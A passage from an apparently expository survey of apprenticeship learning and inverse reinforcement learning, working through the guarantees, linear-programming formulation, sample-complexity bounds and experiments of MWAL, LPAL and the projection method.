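≥ average of w_t·(μ_t − μ_E) − 4Δ/(1−γ)

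≥ v* − 4Δ/(1−γ).

The true weights are one such w, so for large enough T, the learner's value is at least the expert's value plus v* minus ε.

Syed and Schapire's theorem asks for

T ≥ 9 ln k / ( 2(ε′(1−γ))² ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if the planner and the other calculations are exact. For k = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, this gives about 17,000 rounds, against about 56,000 from the 2004 bound. The gap widens quickly with the number of features. With 6,400 of them, MWAL's bound is about 35,000 and the 2004 bound about 8.6 million. These are worst-case figures, though, and they don't settle which method is faster on a given problem. For the gridworld's region features, the tighter estimate of the polytope's size brought the 2004 bound down to about 1,060.

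The constant in the theorem is also doubtful. Syed's full proof, in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), drops the factor of 4 when it undoes the rescaling. If the learner knows μ_E exactly, 17,000 rounds are still enough, because the regret term is then about 9, which is below 10. But the theorem allows two thirds of ε for errors in estimating μ_E, and with the factor restored, the remaining third requires about 121,000 rounds. The missing factor doesn't affect the growth with ln k.

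Other errors weaken the guarantee in proportion to their size. A planner that falls short of optimal by ε_P weakens it by ε_P, and an error in computing the learner's own feature expectations weakens it by twice the error. Representation error has a larger effect. If the features miss the true reward by up to ε_R in some state, the loss can be 2ε_R/(1−γ), which is 200 times ε_R when γ is 0.99. Syed and Schapire also bounded the number of demonstrations and sketched a version for unknown transition probabilities.

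### What the signs buy and what they risk

With the weak expert, matching earns 0.2 under every allowed weighting, because the two totals are equal and the weights add up to 1. The game's solution earns 0.5 under all of them. The extra 0.3 comes entirely from the assumption that neither weight is negative. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, describe this assumption as prior knowledge about which policies are better than others.

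Suppose the assumption is wrong and the true weights are (−1, 0), so the first feature does harm and the second is irrelevant. The learner still takes *a* half the time and earns −0.5, while the expert earns −0.2. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because (−1, 0) is outside the reward class. Yet the demonstrations were evidence that the first feature might be harmful. An expert who always takes *c* may be incompetent or may be competently avoiding something bad, but MWAL assumes incompetence before it has seen any data.

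Syed and Schapire advise including a feature of uncertain sign twice, once as it is and once negated. If the learner exceeds the expert by d on the original, it falls short by d on the copy, and the adversary can put all the weight on whichever is worse for the learner. This forces v* down to 0, and the learner can reach 0 only if d = 0, so it has to match the expert on that feature. If the designer doubles every feature this way, the game becomes feature matching again. MWAL remains fast, since going from 64 to 128 features raises its bound only from about 17,000 to about 20,000. Its better dependence on k therefore doesn't require knowing the signs.

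Uncertainty about the sign of one feature is enough to remove the guarantee of improvement for every feature. If the designer of the weak expert's problem is unsure only about the first feature and doubles it, a policy achieves v* = 0 when its first total is exactly 0.2 and its second total is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The expert's own policy meets these conditions. In practice MWAL would do much better than the guarantee requires. The second feature always has a positive weight, so c is never optimal, and a mixture of a and b with a first total of 0.2 has a second total of 0.8.

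How much the designer knows about the signs of the features can vary. At one extreme, there is a single feature of known sign, so the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and the expert is irrelevant. At the other, the features are an indicator for every state and a negated copy of each. The designer has then said nothing about the reward, and the learner has to visit each state as often as the expert does.

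The game's solution also depends on the units used for each feature. Syed asks whether a simulated car would drive faster if the designer measured its speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and it might. In the three-action example, if the designer records the second feature on a scale half as large, the solution for the weak expert changes from an even mix to 40% a and 60% b. Exact matching doesn't have this problem, because two equal totals stay equal in any units.

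### Fast, bad and absent drivers

The game also works without an expert. Setting μ_E to zero turns v* into the largest total that a policy can guarantee on its worst feature, and MWAL then finds a cautious policy from the features alone. In the three-action example, that policy is again the even mix of a and b, with a value of 0.5. The value can now be negative because there is no expert's policy to copy.

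Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator modelled on Abbeel and Ng's, with three lanes and random traffic. Of the three features, collision was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, off-road was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and speed was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. One expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

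| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduced both experts' figures, faults included. MWAL beat the bad expert on every feature and got the same figures as it did with no expert. With the fast expert, it kept to the top speed, even though slowing down would have prevented more collisions. Syed explains that the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case any slower driver would do worse than the expert.

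The theorem doesn't explain the drop in collisions from 1.1 to 0.5. The fast expert drove at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on every feature, and v* was 0. The projection method's copy also met that standard. Syed's explanation is that multiplicative weights tend to find a policy that does as well as possible on its worst feature, then on its next worst, and so on. But the proof of this for MWAL assumes that no two features tie, and here speed and off-road driving tie at zero. A simpler explanation is that every feature keeps a positive weight in every round, so the planner never returns a policy if another has fewer collisions and does at least as well on every other feature.

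The experiment shows only the benefits of knowing the signs of the features, because its designers chose both the features and their signs. With these features, MWAL would correct the "nasty" driving style that Abbeel and Ng wanted their learner to reproduce.

Beating the expert on average may also be too weak a goal when the demonstrations vary in quality. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) aims for behaviour that is better than every human demonstration on every feature. For each demonstration and each cost feature, its method calculates how far the learner is from beating that demonstration by a set margin. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on the same measure. In both, once the learner beats a demonstration by the margin on a feature, that demonstration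 stops influencing training on that feature, so the best demonstrations matter most. The guarantee depends on the same assumption as MWAL's, that the designer knows which direction is worse for each feature.

### The imitator and the judge

In the post on Arbital, Paul Christiano treats the maximum margin method as a zero-sum game too. The players are the planner, Arthur, and the classifier, Eva, and Arthur wins by passing for the human expert, Hugh. Christiano doesn't discuss MWAL, but he recommends multiplicative weights as a way for the two to play. He describes it as training against all the strategies seen so far, weighted equally, with an added reward for being unpredictable.

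MWAL's weight vector plays the same role as Eva, the judge, but what she can object to depends on the sign assumption. If the designer includes each feature along with its negation, she can flag any difference from the expert. If the designer fixes the signs, she can flag only a shortfall, so a learner that drives more safely than the expert passes even if it drives nothing like the expert. Syed and Schapire wanted exactly this. Christiano wants an agent that plays as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't, so he needs a judge who also flags improvements that a human wouldn't make. He doesn't think this limits imitation to human level, since the experts giving the demonstrations can themselves use AI systems.

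Both games can go wrong if the planner is less capable than the expert. The proof that v* is at least 0 assumes that the learner can respond to any w with a policy as good as the expert's. In Christiano's example of the star that the learner can't collect, MWAL's weights would concentrate on stars, just as Eva's do. Christiano's remedy is to let Hugh inspect the classifier and change how he plays, here by no longer collecting stars, so that Hugh and Arthur are on the same side against Eva. Because the order of moves doesn't matter in such a game, Eva could commit to a classifier before Hugh gives the demonstration, provided she can anticipate how he will approach the task.

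Abbeel and Ng call Eva's output a reward, but Christiano prefers to call it a classifier. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that the rewards in these algorithms are used to distinguish the current policy from the expert's, and need not explain the expert's behaviour. They call the approach reward hedging and apply it to language models that learn to answer questions from examples of correct answers.

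In their setting, the learner has a finite list of candidate rewards, each a different standard for what counts as a correct answer, and one of them is true. Treating each candidate as a feature turns the problem into Syed and Schapire's game. The signs are guaranteed to be right because the true reward puts a weight of 1 on the true candidate and 0 on the others. Suppose only the answer 0 is correct under one candidate, both 0 and 1 are correct under another, and every demonstration shows 0. The data can't rule out either candidate. A learner that commits to one may answer 1 and be wrong, but a learner that hedges answers 0, which is correct under both.

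When the demonstrations are always correct, their algorithm drops every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that would reject the learner's own answer. The total weight never rises, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true reward, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidates, even though it never finds out which of its answers were mistakes. An adaptation of Syed and Schapire's analysis requires a number of demonstrations proportional to (log N)/ε², which Joshi and colleagues reduce to (log N)/ε when the expert is optimal. Their algorithm is hard to run because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model.

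## 2008: apprenticeship learning as a linear program

MWAL calls the planner in every round and returns a mixture of one policy per round, which can mean thousands of policies. Syed points out that the mixture's guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of a policy at the start, and that the overall behaviour is hard to describe if the policies differ a lot. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire replaced the loop with a single linear program whose solution is one stationary policy.

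### Visit counts as variables

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Planning in an MDP with a known reward can be written as a linear program. *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent* (2024) traces this idea to 1960 papers by Manne and de Ghellinck. The usual version has one variable V(s) per state, the value of acting optimally from that state. It minimises Σ D(s)V(s), where D(s) is the probability of starting in s, subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state-action pair.

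Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here that means one variable x(s, a) per state-action pair:

maximise Σ R(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The variables are the entries of an occupancy measure, and the equations, called the Bellman flow constraints, define the polytope of occupancy measures. Each equation sets the flow out of s, on the left, equal to the flow into s, on the right.

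The reward appears only in the linear program's objective. The constraints describe what is possible in the environment, so they still hold when the reward is unknown.

### One stationary policy for each feasible point

Take any x that satisfies the constraints and divide each visit count by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

This is a stationary policy, but does following it really produce the visit counts x? Multiplying the flow constraint for s by π(a | s) gives

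x(s, a) = π(a | s) · [ D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) ].

The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equations as x, because each visit to (s, a) happens either at step 0 or one step after a visit to some state-action pair. It remains to show that the equations have only one solution.

Suppose two solutions differ by d. Subtracting their equations cancels the D(s) terms and leaves d(s, a) = γ π(a | s) Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′). For each pair (s′, a′), the products π(a | s) P(s | s′, a′) sum to 1 over all (s, a), so the sum of the absolute values of d is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero. Syed, Bowling and Schapire reach the same conclusion from a standard fact about matrices.

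Conversely, if some policy π′ produces x, then x(s, a) is π′(a | s) times the visits to s, so π′ must be the ratio defined above. Each feasible point thus belongs to exactly one stationary policy, except for the choice of action in states that the policy never reaches. In those states the ratio is 0/0 and, as *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, the choice is arbitrary. It does not affect the policy's value.

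### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

The expected visit counts of a mixed policy are the average of its components' visit counts, weighted by the mixing probabilities. Because the flow constraints are linear, these averaged counts also satisfy them, so they are the visit counts of a stationary policy. In each state, that policy takes an action with probability equal to the action's averaged count divided by the total for the state. Feature expectations are weighted sums of visit counts, so the stationary policy has the same feature expectations as the mixture and the same value under every w.

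The three-action example can't show this, because its agent makes only one choice. Suppose instead that an agent starts in state s and can either stay there or leave for state e, where it remains forever, and that γ = 0.5.

| Policy | Visits to s, staying | Visits to s, leaving | Visits to e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always leave | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture, half each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

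The mixture makes 1.5 discounted visits to s and stays on 1 of them, so the stationary policy stays with probability 2/3. An agent with that policy is still in s after t steps with probability (2/3)ᵗ, so its discounted visits to s total 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5. It stays on two thirds of them, or 1, which matches the mixture.

Averaging the action probabilities directly would give 1/2, which is wrong because an agent using that probability makes only 1.33 discounted visits to s. "Always stay" needs more weight in s because it makes twice as many visits there.

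The two policies have equal averages but behave differently. Half of the mixture's runs stay in s forever, whereas the stationary policy is certain to leave eventually. But the conversion does not make the driver who picks a lane by coin toss start weaving, because only the left-lane policy contributes visits once the car is in the left lane, so the converted policy stays there.

The conversion also works for the projection method's mixtures, as long as the learner can compute each component's visit counts. Syed, Bowling and Schapire built it into a version of MWAL called MWAL-Dual. In each round, MWAL-Dual uses the dual linear program as its planner and computes the feature totals from the resulting visit counts. After the last round, it averages the visit counts over all rounds and divides each action's average by the total for its state. It has the same guarantee as MWAL. The linear program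 needs the transition probabilities written out in full, which Syed considers a significant drawback. Syed suggests replacing the program with methods by Wang and colleagues that update visit counts directly, some of which learn from experience instead of using the transition probabilities.

Syed proves that no conversion is necessary if no two features tie in the game's best solution, because MWAL's last policy is then good enough on its own after sufficiently many rounds. With the weak expert, the features tie at an advantage of 0.3 each. The last policy is then a or b alone, and either one earns 0 if all the weight is on the other feature.

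### The LPAL program

LPAL, short for Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning, does away with the rounds. It solves this program once:

maximise B over B and x

subject to B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E(i) for every feature i,

Σₐ x(s, a) = D(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

In the first line of constraints, the sum is the learner's total for feature i, so the right side is its advantage over the expert on that feature. B cannot exceed any of these k advantages. Maximising B therefore makes the smallest advantage as large as possible, and the resulting value is by definition the game value v*. The program needs no variables for the adversary, because the adversary always has a best reply that puts all the weight on a single feature.

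The other two lines restrict x to visit counts that some policy can produce. Dividing each action's visit count in the solution by the total for its state gives the policy.

The program is large but manageable. For a 48-by-48 grid with four moves, its variables are 9,216 visit counts and B, and it has 2,304 flow constraints plus one per feature. The payoff matrix of the same game has 4^2,304 columns.

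The program for the weak expert is small enough to solve by hand. Let p_a, p_b and p_c be the visit counts for the three actions in the start state. Nothing flows back into that state, so its flow constraint is p_a + p_b + p_c = 1. The visits y to the final state behind action a satisfy y = 0.5 p_a + 0.5 y, so y = p_a, and likewise for b and c. With μ_E = (0.2, 0.2), the feature constraints become

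B ≤ p_a + 0.2 p_c − 0.2

B ≤ p_b + 0.2 p_c − 0.2.

Adding them and substituting 1 − p_c for p_a + p_b gives 2B ≤ 0.6 − 0.6 p_c, so B is at most 0.3. B reaches 0.3 only when p_c = 0 and p_a = p_b = 0.5, so the solution is the same even split between a and b as in the game.

For the mixing expert, the same addition gives 2B ≤ −0.6 p_c, so the best B is 0, again as in the game.

Adding the two constraints with equal weight amounts to using the adversary's best weights, (0.5, 0.5). The same property holds for the program in general. The variables of its dual are the reward weights and the value function. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) proved in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* that the learned policy is optimal for the weights that solve the dual. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, the dual's solutions are exactly the weights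 in the class for which the expert is optimal. A solver that returns both the primal and dual solutions therefore also does inverse reinforcement learning, though the reward remains as ambiguous as before.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose the estimate of each of the expert's feature totals is off by at most ε. The policy that achieves v* still has an estimated advantage of at least v* − ε on every feature, so B is at least that large. The learned policy's true advantage can be smaller than B by another ε. Hence

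learner's value ≥ expert's value + v* − 2ε.

MWAL's guarantee has the same form as LPAL's but includes extra terms for regret and planner error, while LPAL's only error is the solver's numerical tolerance. But MWAL works with any planner, including one that learns from a simulator, while LPAL needs every transition probability. Kamoutsi and colleagues call the exact program intractable for large problems, and later versions use function approximation to shrink it.

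LPAL also assumes that the designer knows the sign of every feature. If the designer instead adds a negated copy of every feature, as with MWAL, the program minimises the largest difference between the learner's and the expert's totals on any feature.

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *ROIL* that this version can fail to recover the expert even when the data contain the expert's action in every state. To see why, suppose that in the two-state example above the expert always stays in s, and the teacher also demonstrates the only action in e, a state this expert never reaches. With one demonstration of each and one feature per state-action pair, the estimated visit counts are 1 for staying, 0 for leaving and 1 for e. No policy can produce these counts, because the only way to reach e is to leave s. The closest feasible point is (1, 0.5, 0.5), the visit counts of the policy that leaves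 a third of the time, whereas behavioural cloning would copy the expert and always stay.

### Running times in 2008

Syed, Bowling and Schapire timed the algorithms on gridworlds much like those of Abbeel and Ng. The expert was optimal, and the learner received the expert's exact feature totals. They ran MWAL with two standard planners: value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The table gives the average time in seconds, over 10 trials, that each method took on an ordinary desktop computer to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's.

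| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.43 | 5.78 | 46.99 | 1.46 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114.12 | 85.26 | 3,651.70 | 30.52 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,873.93 | 1,469.56 | 29,988.85 | 588.60 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.37 | 35.33 | 791.61 | 8.62 |
| 48 × 48 | 576 | 575.34 | 352.15 | 847.38 | 16.33 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,320.71 | 1,402.10 | 1,128.32 | 11.14 |

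LPAL was the fastest in every case, but its lead depended mostly on the number of features. On the largest grid, with 64 regions, it was 2.5 times as fast as the best MWAL variant. On the 48 by 48 grid, with 2,304 regions, it was about 100 times as fast. The ordinary MWAL variants slow down roughly in proportion to the number of features, because in each round they evaluate the new policy once per feature. MWAL-Dual computes all the totals from one set of visit counts, so extra features add little to its running time. However, it starts the solver afresh in every round, and this overhead brought its running time to more than eight hours on the largest grid.

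LPAL took less time with 2,304 regions than with 576. Syed, Bowling and Schapire suggest that additional constraints often make a linear program easier to solve. Speed in practice also has little to do with the worst-case bound, which grows as the size of the program to the power 3.5 and is about 10^19 steps for the largest grid.

Only someone who knows the true reward can tell when a policy reaches 95% of the expert's value. In real use the true reward is unknown, so MWAL would have to run for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and the comparison may understate LPAL's lead.

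### Poor experts and tied solutions

The gridworlds could not reveal LPAL's main weakness. Every policy's region totals add up to the same number, so a policy that exceeds the expert's total in one region must fall short in another, which makes v* zero. Every solution of the program therefore matches the expert on every feature and earns the same reward as the expert.

For a second test, Syed, Bowling and Schapire returned to the driving simulator with its three features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. They designed three experts, each the best possible driver on one feature and mediocre on the other two. When the true reward was the expert's best feature, both methods equalled the expert. The table shows the average values over 10,000 random draws of the true weights.

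| Expert | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Expert's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods improved on every expert, but LPAL achieved only 28% to 39% of MWAL's improvement.

The two algorithms have the same guarantee, but more than one policy can satisfy it, and they choose different ones. No policy can beat the fast expert on speed, so v* is 0. Any policy that drives just as fast and does no worse on the other two features is optimal, whether it collides as often as the expert or far less, because B measures only the smallest advantage, which is zero in either case. Syed, Bowling and Schapire describe the linear program's result as a failure to break ties well among policies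 that are better than the expert's. MWAL breaks ties better because its weights stay positive on every feature.

The same thing happens when the designer doubles only the first feature in the weak expert's problem. MWAL reaches a second total of 0.8, but an LPAL solver may return the expert's own policy, whose second total is 0.2.

The size of the gap in the driving test depends on how the test scores a policy. A policy's value is linear in the weights, so averaging it over 10,000 random draws of the weights is nearly the same as using one reward that weights the three features equally, which is the reward MWAL plans for in its first round. The scale of the scores is also odd. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible totals are 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other two features, so no policy could average more than 6.67 if the weights added up to 1. The scores are consistent with drawing each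 weight separately between 0 and 1, which would raise the ceiling to 10.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire recommend LPAL for problems with many states or features, and MWAL when the expert may be far from optimal. A second linear program could also break the ties by holding B at its optimum and maximising the sum of the feature totals, which gives 0.8 in the example with the doubled feature. But the sum depends on the features' units, so by choosing the units the designer would be making part of the trade-off that was supposed to come from the demonstrations.

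Junca and Leiva (2025) make such a judgement explicit in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*. The designer supplies a prior guess at the reward, and a penalty keeps the adversary's choice close to it. The problem is the original game if there is no penalty. A strong penalty makes the learner mostly optimise the guess, so every feature that matters in the guess still influences the policy.

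Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that the adversary can pick a reward that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Their method samples 2,000 rewards that fit the demonstrations and balances average performance against performance in the worst cases. In a small gridworld with one demonstration, it beat a signed-weight version of LPAL on both measures. LPAL's policy was highly random and did not always reach the exit quickly, because it was optimized to reproduce the demonstration's feature totals. But the program printed in their appendix has a sign error that forces the learner to differ from the expert by the same amount on every feature. If the experiment used that version, it is weak evidence against LPAL.

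## How many demonstrations the early guarantees need, and the first objections

The algorithms of 2004, 2007 and 2008 all need the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, but the learner has only an estimate averaged over m demonstrated trajectories. The early papers give a value of m sufficient for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability the designer chooses.

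### The 2004 bound

The calculation uses two standard results, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent random numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of k events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Abbeel and Ng apply Hoeffding's inequality to one feature at a time. Each trajectory gives one discounted total for the feature, and multiplying it by 1−γ puts it between 0 and 1. The inequality applies because the m trajectories are independent, even though the steps within each one depend on each other. By the union bound, the probability that any of the k rescaled averages is off by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

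Half of the tolerance ε is for estimation error. The other half is for the algorithm's loop, which stops once its mixture is within ε/2 of the estimate. The 2004 proof measures both halves as Euclidean distances. If k totals are each off by e, the Euclidean error is √k · e, so each total has to be accurate to ε/(2√k), which means τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Setting 2k exp(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives

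m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

For k = 64, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is about 100,000 trajectories.

### Measuring the error per feature

Syed and Schapire removed the factor k in front of the logarithm. Their weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so an error in the estimate changes the expert's value by a weighted average of the k feature errors, which can't exceed the largest of them. Each total therefore only has to be accurate to within some ε′, with no factor of √k.

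Their features range from −1 to 1, an interval twice as wide, which changes the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality to −τ²m/2. With τ = (1−γ)ε′, the same steps give

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

If every other calculation is exact, ε′ is a third of ε. The table compares the two bounds for the same γ, ε and δ as before.

| Features | 2004 bound | 2007 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 |
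| 6,400 | 16 million | 22,000 |
| 65,536 | 194 million | 27,000 |

The 2004 bound is smaller when there are fewer than nine features, because the 2007 theorem splits ε into three parts and allows features to take a wider range of values.

The reduction in demonstrations doesn't depend on the game-theoretic formulation, because under the 2004 condition ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the error in the expert's value is also at most the largest feature error. Dropping the factor k from the 2004 bound leaves about 1,600 trajectories. Syed and Schapire believed that the projection method needs no more demonstrations than MWAL, and cited a personal communication from Abbeel.

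This is right if the estimate lies in the feature polytope. Otherwise the projection method approaches the point in the polytope closest to the estimate in Euclidean distance, which may replace small errors on many features with a large error on one. With 64 features, that error can be up to 4.5 times the largest error in the estimate. LPAL with a negated copy of every feature minimises the largest difference from the estimate on any feature, so its error is at most twice the largest error in the estimate.

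The argument has since become routine. For example, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines truncation, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound in the same way for experts who also obey constraints.

### What the bounds leave out

Neither bound contains the number of states. A grid with a billion cells and 64 regions needs no more demonstrations than the 128-by-128 grid, because the learner estimates 64 numbers in both cases and already knows how the environment works. The last row of the table corresponds to the smaller grid with one feature for each of its 65,536 state-action pairs, for which the 2007 bound only doubles.

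However, the limit on the weights can make m, the number of demonstrations needed, look smaller than it is. Suppose the true reward is 1 in each of n regions, so the weights add up to n. Dividing the weights by n brings them within the limit, but a gap of ε under the scaled reward is a gap of nε under the original. To keep the original tolerance, the designer has to divide ε by n, which multiplies m by n². The number of states therefore still affects how many demonstrations are needed when each state has its own feature and many states have a reward.

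The same rescaling makes ε = 10 a lenient target on Abbeel and Ng's grids. About six regions have a reward, and their weights add to 1, so the largest weight is typically around 0.3. An agent that stayed in the best region forever would earn about 30. To guarantee 95% of that, ε must be 1.5, for which the 2004 bound is about 4.5 million trajectories, although a few were enough to come close to the expert in the experiment.

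One reason for the difference is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which each feature's total is either 0 or the maximum. On the grid, the 64 rescaled totals of a trajectory add up to 1, so they can't all vary that much. McDiarmid's inequality, which is related to Hoeffding's but can be applied to the whole vector at once, reduces the number of demonstrations required for ε = 10 from 100,000 to about 3,000. Another reason is that the bound covers every reward in the class, whereas the experiment tested one sparse reward per grid and scored the best policy on the list.

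The highway experiment used a single two-minute trajectory for each driving style, which fell even further short of the number the theory requires. For m = 1 and 15 features, the 2004 bound guarantees only that the gap is below about 14 times the largest possible feature total, which is true of any policy.

*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measures this looseness. It rearranges Syed and Schapire's formula to bound the performance gap for a given number of demonstrations, then compares the result with a bound obtained by sampling rewards that fit the demonstrations. On a navigation task with the projection method, the sampled bound was two to three orders of magnitude tighter. Hoeffding's approach would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the sampled bound from one. However, the sampled bound relies on a model of how the expert chooses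 actions, while Hoeffding's holds for any expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) and later papers took up the separate question of how few demonstrations any method could need.

### The error budget

Sampling noise is only one source of error. The 2007 theorem combines them all in one condition:

ε ≥ 3ε′ + 2ε_H + ε_P + 2ε_F + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

Syed's full proof shows where the coefficients come from. The learner uses the estimate of μ_E twice, once to set up the game and once to compare its policy with the expert's, so sampling noise contributes 2ε′ and truncating the trajectories contributes 2ε_H. The third ε′ covers MWAL's regret. The planner's shortfall ε_P counts once. The error ε_F in the learner's own feature totals counts twice, because the algorithm replaces true totals with estimates and later converts back. The representation error ε_R affects both the learner's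 and the expert's values, and can accumulate over the whole trajectory in each.

Here is one way to spend a tolerance of 10 when γ = 0.99:

| Source of error | Assumed size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories cut after 691 steps | ε_H = 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Planner short of optimal | ε_P = 1 | 1.0 |
| Learner's feature totals | ε_F = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reward not exactly linear in the features | ε_R = 0.01 | 2.0 |
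| Sampling noise and regret | ε′ = 1.93 | 5.8 |

Reducing ε′ from 3.33 to 1.93 raises the number of demonstrations needed from 14,000 to about 42,000. Longer trajectories and more computation can reduce the first three errors, but only better features can reduce the fourth, ε_R. If ε_R were 0.05, it would use up the entire tolerance, and no number of demonstrations would give the guarantee.

Abbeel and Ng say that performance degrades gracefully when the features miss part of the reward, ε, with a loss of O(‖ε‖∞). This notation omits a factor of 2/(1−γ), which the loss can reach in a simple case. Two states have identical features, but the true reward is ε_R higher than the features indicate in the first state and ε_R lower in the second. If the expert stays in the first and the learner stays in the second, all their feature totals match, yet the learner loses 2ε_R at every step.

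### When the transition probabilities are unknown

All of this assumes that the learner can compute or simulate what its own policies would do. Syed and Schapire sketched a version of MWAL that learns the transition probabilities from the same demonstrations:

1. Record what happened each time the expert took a given action in a given state.
2. Keep the state-action pairs that the expert visited often, and use the observed frequencies as their transition probabilities.
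3. Send every other pair to a "dead state" that has no exit.
4. Run MWAL in this model.

The model is deliberately pessimistic. This requires the dead state to have the lowest possible value of every feature, so that a policy gains nothing in the model by entering unfamiliar states. The policy's real value is then at least about as high as the model predicts.

The model must also predict the expert's own value accurately, and Abbeel and Ng (2005) use the Simulation Lemma to show this. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* states the lemma for tasks that last H steps with rewards up to R_max. Suppose the estimated transition probabilities are within ε of the true ones on some set of state-action pairs, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. If a policy stays inside the set with probability at least 1 − η, its predicted value is off by at most H²εR_max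 + ηHR_max. The expert rarely leaves the pairs it visits often, so a model that is accurate on those pairs is enough to predict its value.

The bound now depends directly on the number of states. Ignoring logarithms, the learner needs about |S|²/ε² visits to a state-action pair to estimate its distribution over |S| possible next states to within ε. It can ignore any pair that the expert visits with probability below ε/(|S||A|), since all such pairs together have probability at most ε. But collecting enough visits to a pair just above that threshold takes about |S|³|A|/ε³ trajectories, and Syed and Schapire's requirement grows at this rate.

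For the 128-by-128 grid, |S|³|A| is about 18 trillion. Most of this comes from allowing a move to end in any cell. A designer who knows that each move has at most five possible outcomes can replace |S|² with 25, which reduces the product to about 1.6 million.

The learner in the 2005 paper supplements the demonstrations with its own trials. It runs its best policy on the real system, adds the resulting data to the model and plans again until it performs about as well as the teacher. If a policy does worse than the model predicted, it must have visited state-action pairs that the model describes badly, so each failure supplies the missing data. The paper assumes a known reward, which the learner needs to judge its trials. The authors wanted to avoid deliberate exploration, the paper explains, because their autonomous helicopter first crashed when a human pilot was testing its flight limits.

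### Features in the wrong units

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argued that the 2004 guarantee holds only if the designer scales the features as the true reward does. In their example, a policy matches the expert's total for one of two features and falls ε short on the other. If the second feature's scale grows with its weight fixed, the policy's value falls without limit relative to the expert's.

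In the three-action example, the mixing expert's totals are (0.6, 0.4) and the true weights are (1, 0). Suppose the designer records the first feature in units ten times as large, which divides its values by ten. Action a becomes (0.1, 0), c becomes (0.02, 0.2), and the expert's totals become (0.06, 0.4). The projection method starts from "always c". The first weights are (0.04, 0.2), the planner returns b, and the new mixture is about 75% c and 25% b. Its distance from the expert is 0.045, which is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the method stops. In the original units, the expert earns 0.6 and the learner 0.15.

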